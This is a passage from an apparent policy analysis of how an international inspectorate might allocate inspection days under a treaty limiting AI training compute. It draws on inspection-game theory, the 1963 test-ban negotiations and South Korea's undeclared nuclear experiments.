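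Telling a state why its weight changed would help correct plain mistakes. If the inspectorate tells Belvar that its weight rose because satellite images seem to show a new server hall, Belvar can open the building and prove that it is a cold store. The treaty could require a written explanation whenever a weight changes, along with the evidence, except for protected sources. The schedule of visits should stay secret, because a state that knows where inspectors will go next can remove evidence before they arrive.

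A right of appeal needs a body to hear it. An appeal to the council of governments would favor states with allies. A panel of independent technical experts would be fairer, though governments would compete to appoint them. The extra inspections should continue while the panel deliberates. If an appeal suspended them, Belvar could appeal every time, and under a limit of 10^24 operations it could break the treaty in less than six hours without them.

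Appeals by the inspected state also correct only one kind of bias, because Belvar will contest a weight that is too high but Arden will never contest one that is too low. Russia's complaint about South Korea, for example, was about leniency. The treaty could therefore let any member ask the panel to review another state's low weight, perhaps once a year, and require the inspectorate to publish how often it met its goals in each country. Together these measures would probably satisfy a government that feared careless or prejudiced staff, but they would not satisfy one that objected to any international judgment.

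### Three inspections or seven

Governments that distrust judgment often ask for a fixed number of inspections instead, as the nuclear powers did when they negotiated a comprehensive test ban. Instruments could detect underground shocks in the Soviet Union but could not always distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake, so the American government wanted to inspect some of the sites. It had once asked for about twenty inspections a year, but by early 1963 it was asking for seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three because he suspected the inspections were really for espionage. American senators suspected that a low number would let him cheat.

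Seismology affected how many inspections were needed, since better instruments left fewer doubtful shocks to visit, but it could not settle the choice between three and seven. If there were 70 doubtful shocks in a year and one was a nuclear test, inspectors choosing sites at random would have a 4% chance of visiting the right one with three inspections and a 10% chance with seven. If five of the shocks were tests, the chances of visiting at least one would be 20% and 42%. Seven is clearly better, but neither number makes detection likely. No calculation could determine how much risk the two governments should accept or how many foreign inspectors they should tolerate.

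The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests from outside. It left underground testing legal and provided for no inspections.

Capacity-based allocation would allow the same bargaining. A proportional rule gives Arden 95% of the inspection days, but governments still have to agree on the total. If they cut it from 1,000 days to 430, Belvar's share falls from 50 days to about 21, even though the formula treats every state alike.

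## What misplaced trust would cost

Even a politically unbiased inspectorate can misjudge a country. If it trusts a government that is ready to cheat, it sends too few inspectors and may miss a violation. If it distrusts one that meant to comply, it wastes inspection days and gives that government a grievance. Mathematicians have studied how much inspection is enough since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned the first serious work on "inspection games".

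### When a government would cheat

In an inspection game, an inspector who cannot check everything faces someone who might gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, divide the research on these games into three periods. Until 1968, researchers mostly studied inspections under a nuclear test ban. They then studied accounting for nuclear material and, after about 1985, treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, as well as the failures in Iraq and North Korea.

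Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, starts with ticket inspectors in Munich. A passenger who buys a ticket pays the fare, and a passenger without one pays a fine if an inspector checks. Cheating stops paying when the chance of a check multiplied by the fine equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, inspectors would have to check one passenger in twenty.

For a treaty, Avenhaus sets a state's payoff at zero if it complies. Let *g* be its gain if it cheats undetected, *s* the penalty if inspectors catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Cheating then brings (1 − *p*)*g* − *ps* on average, and the government complies if this is below zero, which means

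*p* > *g*/(*g* + *s*).

To deter cheating, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% if the gain equals the penalty, and 80% if the gain is four times the penalty. Avenhaus adds that when some kinds of cheating bring larger gains than others, inspectors have to put the most effort into the kinds with the largest gains. This favours state-level judgment, provided somebody can tell which kinds those are.

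Arms control officials have often complained that analysts of treaty inspections always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would gain by cheating. Still, according to the book chapter *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases. For most governments the gain from cheating, *g*, is probably small or even negative.

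False alarms complicate the result because they hurt both the inspector and the honest state. An inspector who expected everyone to comply would rather skip the checks, and a government that guessed this would cheat. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this problem by credibly announcing the checks in advance and always carrying them out. A published capacity formula is such an announcement. Published weights for each state's record could also work, but a judgment that the inspectorate keeps private gives a government little basis for predicting the checks.

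In the foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger's *Inspection Games over Time* (2020), Akira Okada points out that if inspectors assume a violation and only want to find it quickly, their best plan depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To deter a violation, they also need political quantities: what the government stands to gain and lose. Capacity-based allocation uses only technical quantities. An inspectorate that wanted to deter each state at the lowest cost would need estimates of *g* and *s*, but the IAEA says it leaves a government's intentions out of its path analysis.

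### Inspection games and the routes to a bomb

In *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by turning acquisition path analysis into an inspection game. They wanted "differentiation without discrimination", so that inspection plans could differ between countries without anyone rating the governments.

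Experts grade each step towards weapons material from 0 (very attractive) to 3 (very unattractive) for technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the step's weight, and the weights along a route add up to its length. Software then lists every technically plausible route. The state's gain from completing route *i* is

*d*ᵢ = *l*₁/*l*ᵢ,

where *l*ᵢ is the length of that route and *l*₁ the length of the shortest. The easiest route is therefore worth 1, and a route twice as long is worth 0.5. If getting caught costs 1 and there are no false alarms, inspectors need a detection probability above 50% on the easiest route but only above 33% on the longer one.

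The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. An inspectorate can repeat the calculation for different budgets to find the cheapest set of checks that makes compliance the state's best choice.

The easiest route to a bomb has a value of 1 in every country, however much its government wants one. Two countries with the same industry, facing the same checks and penalties, would therefore get the same inspection plan. That is fair to both, but it cannot help an inspectorate that suspects one more than the other.

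The method also needs the chance of detecting work at sites that nobody has declared. Listner and colleagues call estimating it "an unsolved task" and suggest four ways to begin:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Assume 90% detection, as at declared plants, if inspectors use every measure, and 45% if they use half | Nearly impossible to check |
| Bayes' theorem | Work out from the evidence how likely a secret activity is, and raise an alarm above a set level | Needs a starting probability |
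| History | Divide past violations that inspectors missed by all past violations | Very few cases |
| Process | Estimate the errors at each of five stages of handling information, then combine them | Someone must still estimate each error |

Small errors add up quickly in the last method. If each stage has a 10% chance of losing the evidence, the chance of missing the violation is 41%. Another weakness of the historical method is that it makes inspectors look better than they are, because analysts can count only the missed violations that later came to light.

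In the second method, trust affects the starting probability. Listner and colleagues note that an inspectorate would have to use the same starting probability for every state to avoid discrimination, and admit that this hardly reflects reality. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) proposed an earlier solution that also depended on a subjective rating, in that case of each location's importance.

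The IAEA now has its own path analysis software, Pathfinder. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues (2026) describe it as part of a project to make the plans for different states more consistent. Consistency gives some protection against bias, but staff who follow the same procedure can still be wrong about a country.

### An illustration with three states

The numbers here are an illustration and do not describe real countries. Suppose that *x* inspection days in a state with compute *c* give a detection probability of

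*p* = 1 − e^(−*x*/*c*).

Each extra day adds less than the one before. The units are such that a state with *c* = 10 needs ten days for a 63% chance of detection. Putting this into the condition for deterrence gives the days required:

*x* = *c* ln(1 + *g*/*s*).

The ratio *g*/*s* can be called the state's temptation. The number of inspection days required rises in proportion to compute but only slowly with temptation. The inspectorate has 150 days for states A, B and C.

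| State | Compute | Temptation | Detection needed | Days needed | Days under capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.5 | 33% | 41 | 100 |
| B | 40 | 4 | 80% | 64 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 90% | 23 | 10 |

Allocating inspection days by capacity gives a 63% chance of detecting cheating in each of the three states. That deters A, which gets 59 more days than it needs, but B and C cheat. Assessors who know how tempted each state is to cheat can deter all three with 128 days. If they give the remaining 22 days to A, the chance of detection there is 47%, above the 33% needed to deter it.

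Suppose the inspectorate has misjudged A, and A's true temptation is 1.5. Deterring A then takes a 60% chance of detection, which requires 92 days of inspection, but A gets only 63. A therefore cheats, and it has two-thirds of the compute. The capacity rule would still have deterred A, though not B or C. The inspectorate would need about 179 days to avoid both trusting A too much and inspecting B and C too little.

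Underestimating temptation by a factor of three leaves the inspectorate 51 days short in state A, 38 in B and 10 in C. Guarding against misplaced trust therefore takes the most extra days in A, which has the most compute, although A may well also have the best record.

Misplaced distrust can do damage too. If B's temptation is actually 0.5, it needs only 16 days of inspection, and the assessors are wasting another 48 on it. This doesn't weaken deterrence while there are days to spare. But if they have also misjudged A, their distrust of B leaves A free to cheat, when moving those 48 days to A would deter all three states within the budget.

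To compare the rules, suppose that every state cheats unless the inspectorate deters it, and that an undetected violation does harm in proportion to the state's compute. Under the capacity rule, the expected harm is about 18 units, all from B and C. Under the judgment rule, it is zero if the assessors are right about A and roughly 53 units if they are wrong. The judgment rule therefore leads to less expected harm unless the chance of misjudging A exceeds about 34%.

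Under a very low limit on training, a violation might do the same harm in any state. Judgment would then do better even if the assessors were certain to be wrong about A, because one state would cheat instead of two.

A cautious inspectorate could also give A the 92 days it would need in the bad case, C the 23 it needs, and B the remaining 35. B would then cheat, with a 59% chance of getting caught. The expected harm is about 17 units, slightly less than under the capacity rule, and it doesn't depend on which estimate of A is right. This resembles a guaranteed minimum for the largest state, though B's neighbours would dislike it.

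Raising the penalty may take fewer resources than any of this. If the penalty doubles in all three states, each state's temptation halves, and the total time needed to guard against both mistakes falls from 179 days to 117. But large states are hard to punish. If other countries depend on A's chips and cloud services, A's penalty could be low and its temptation high, even though its government has always behaved well. Assessors who looked only at A's record would miss this.

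A government has less reason to comply if it expects to be accused whatever it does. Suppose a false alarm does A half as much harm as the real penalty and happens one year in five. Deterring A then takes a 40% chance of detection instead of 33%, or 51 days of inspection instead of 41.

### Caps, random visits and speed

The curve in the example rises steeply at first and then flattens, but real inspections may start slowly because inspectors have to learn a site before they can notice anything odd. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, find that the shape of the curve can reverse the advice. The inspector should spread effort among states if each extra day adds less than the last, but concentrate on one state chosen at random if each adds more.

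Suppose *x* days of inspection in a state give a (*x*/10)² chance of detecting a violation, and inspectors have ten days for two identical states. Spending five days in each gives a 25% chance of detection in both. Choosing one state by lot and spending all ten days there gives each state a 50% chance of detection. Governments would probably find a lottery hard to defend at home, but it doesn't require judging anyone's character.

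Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that fixing limits in advance on how inspection effort is distributed can waste much of it. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) studies a single violator with several sites and an inspector whose effort at each site is limited. If the limit at any site is too low to deter cheating, the violator cheats there, and increasing the inspector's total effort cannot prevent it. In the illustration, a cap of 15 days would limit the chance of detection in C to 78%, so C would cheat however many days the inspectorate had in total.

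Deutsch and colleagues find that extra resources can leave the inspector worse off. Heavier inspection makes the most tempting sites less attractive, so the violator begins to use others too. When this happens, the inspector's payoff can drop.

The timing of inspections matters as much as their number. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) covers a game in which the inspector spreads a fixed number of visits over a larger number of periods, and the inspected party can count them. If the inspector commits to a suitable random schedule, the inspected party complies as long as visits remain, but is free to cheat after the last one.

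If a treaty allowed exactly two visits a year, in two months drawn at random, both would fall in the first half of the year about 23% of the time. The government would then know by July that nobody was coming until January. The inspectorate could instead draw lots every month, with a one-in-six chance of a visit. The average would still be two a year, but inspectors could come in any month. Some years would have more than two visits, so governments would have to accept an average rather than a strict annual limit.

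A violation may also be over before inspectors arrive. *Timely inspection and deterrence* is about inspections that must detect a violation within a critical time. Under a limit of 10^27 operations, a forbidden run would last twelve days in Arden and almost eight months in Belvar. Inspectors making five visits a year at random moments would have a 15% chance of catching the run in progress in Arden and a 96% chance in Belvar. Arden would need about a hundred visits a year to match Belvar's figure, roughly in proportion to its chips. Under a limit of 10^24 operations, visits would hardly help, and inspectors would need to monitor continuously.

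Undeclared sites weaken both rules. Suppose C has a hidden data centre, and the inspectorate has a 30% chance of learning about it from chip sales or satellite images, however many days it spends at declared sites. That would deter only a government with a temptation below 0.43, so it would not deter even A.

Governments also change, so a country's record may describe a previous one. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that A's temptation rises from 0.5 to 1.5 and stays there. If assessors re-examine A every year and notice any change, they seldom run much risk. If they leave a favourable conclusion unexamined for nine years, the chance that it is out of date reaches 37%, which is high enough that the capacity rule does better.

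### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers. The country had been under comprehensive safeguards since 1975, and it made the disclosure with its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which had entered into force that February. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) shows that this was a less straightforward success for openness than it looks.

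| Undeclared activity | Date | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment of uranium | 1979–81 | The IAEA asked about it after finding open-source information |
| Separation of plutonium | 1982 | Inspectors' samples contained traces |
| Conversion of uranium to metal | 1980s | Partly through inspectors' checks in 2004 |
| Laser enrichment of uranium | 2000 | South Korea declared it in August 2004 |

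The quantities were tiny. The laser experiments produced 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to about 10% on average and 77% at most. In the plutonium experiment, scientists irradiated 2.5 kg of depleted uranium in a research reactor in Seoul and then dissolved it. The irradiation produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8 kg that IAEA inspectors aim to detect.

Inspectors found traces of plutonium in November 1997, when samples from shielded rooms at the Seoul reactor contained two suspicious particles. The sampling technique was fairly new there, so the IAEA treated the result with caution and did not begin consultations until December 1999. South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work at first. A second set of results confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea admitted the experiment the following March, more than six years after the first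 samples.

More inspection days might have helped in 1982, since an inspector who looked at the right moment could have noticed that South Korea's inventory was wrong. The inventory for 31 May listed the uranium as still inside the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it. But routine checks were not meant to find such small amounts, and sampling later detected what they had missed.

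Extra days at declared sites would not have let inspectors into the laser laboratory. The IAEA asked to visit it in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. After the protocol took effect, South Korea let inspectors in but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its declaration, and it still insisted that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

The protocol's wider duty to declare probably led South Korea to disclose the laser experiments, though the IAEA's earlier requests had already shown where it was looking. South Korea said its government had learned of the experiments only in June 2004. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, the research institute responsible seems to have thought it could conceal them because the amount of material was so small. In the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Pattern Seen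 in S. Korea*, people familiar with the investigation said researchers had tried to block inspections and cover up evidence.

Inspectors then made three trips, totaling about fifteen days of visits. They found conversion work that was missing even from the August declaration. Inspection days were useful once inspectors had access, records and people to interview.

A rule based on the country's record might not have picked out South Korea in time. By early 2003 the IAEA knew of unexplained plutonium traces and had been refused a visit, so an assessor could reasonably have asked for more inspection. But the visits were voluntary transparency measures, and South Korea broke no rule by refusing them. Its earlier history might not have settled the matter either. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, South Korea had a nuclear weapons programme before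 1975 and dropped it under American pressure. An assessor might treat that as a warning or as evidence that an ally would keep the country in line.

The case also does not fit well into an inspection game, which treats a state as a single player. South Korea said that only the president of the research institute had authorised the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. If so, the people who gained from the experiments would not have faced the penalty, and a threat against the government would not have deterred them.

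The penalty was light. According to the IAEA's account of the chairman's conclusion, the agency's board called South Korea's failure to report a serious concern in November 2004. The board also noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued, and it welcomed the country's corrective actions.

Leniency of this kind encourages governments to confess. A government with something to hide will confess if the penalty for confessing is less than *p* × *s*, the chance of discovery times the full penalty for concealment. If it expects a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty for confessing has to be less than a fifth of the full penalty. The Additional Protocol raised the chance of discovery, which made confession more attractive. Punishing confession as severely as concealment would deter disclosures like South Korea's, but letting every confession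 go unpunished would make experiments less risky to try.

An AI inspectorate might have less time to correct a mistake than nuclear inspectors had in Seoul, where plutonium traces were still in the reactor's shielded rooms fifteen years after the experiment. The main evidence of a forbidden training run may be logs that the operator can delete and a model it can copy to another country.
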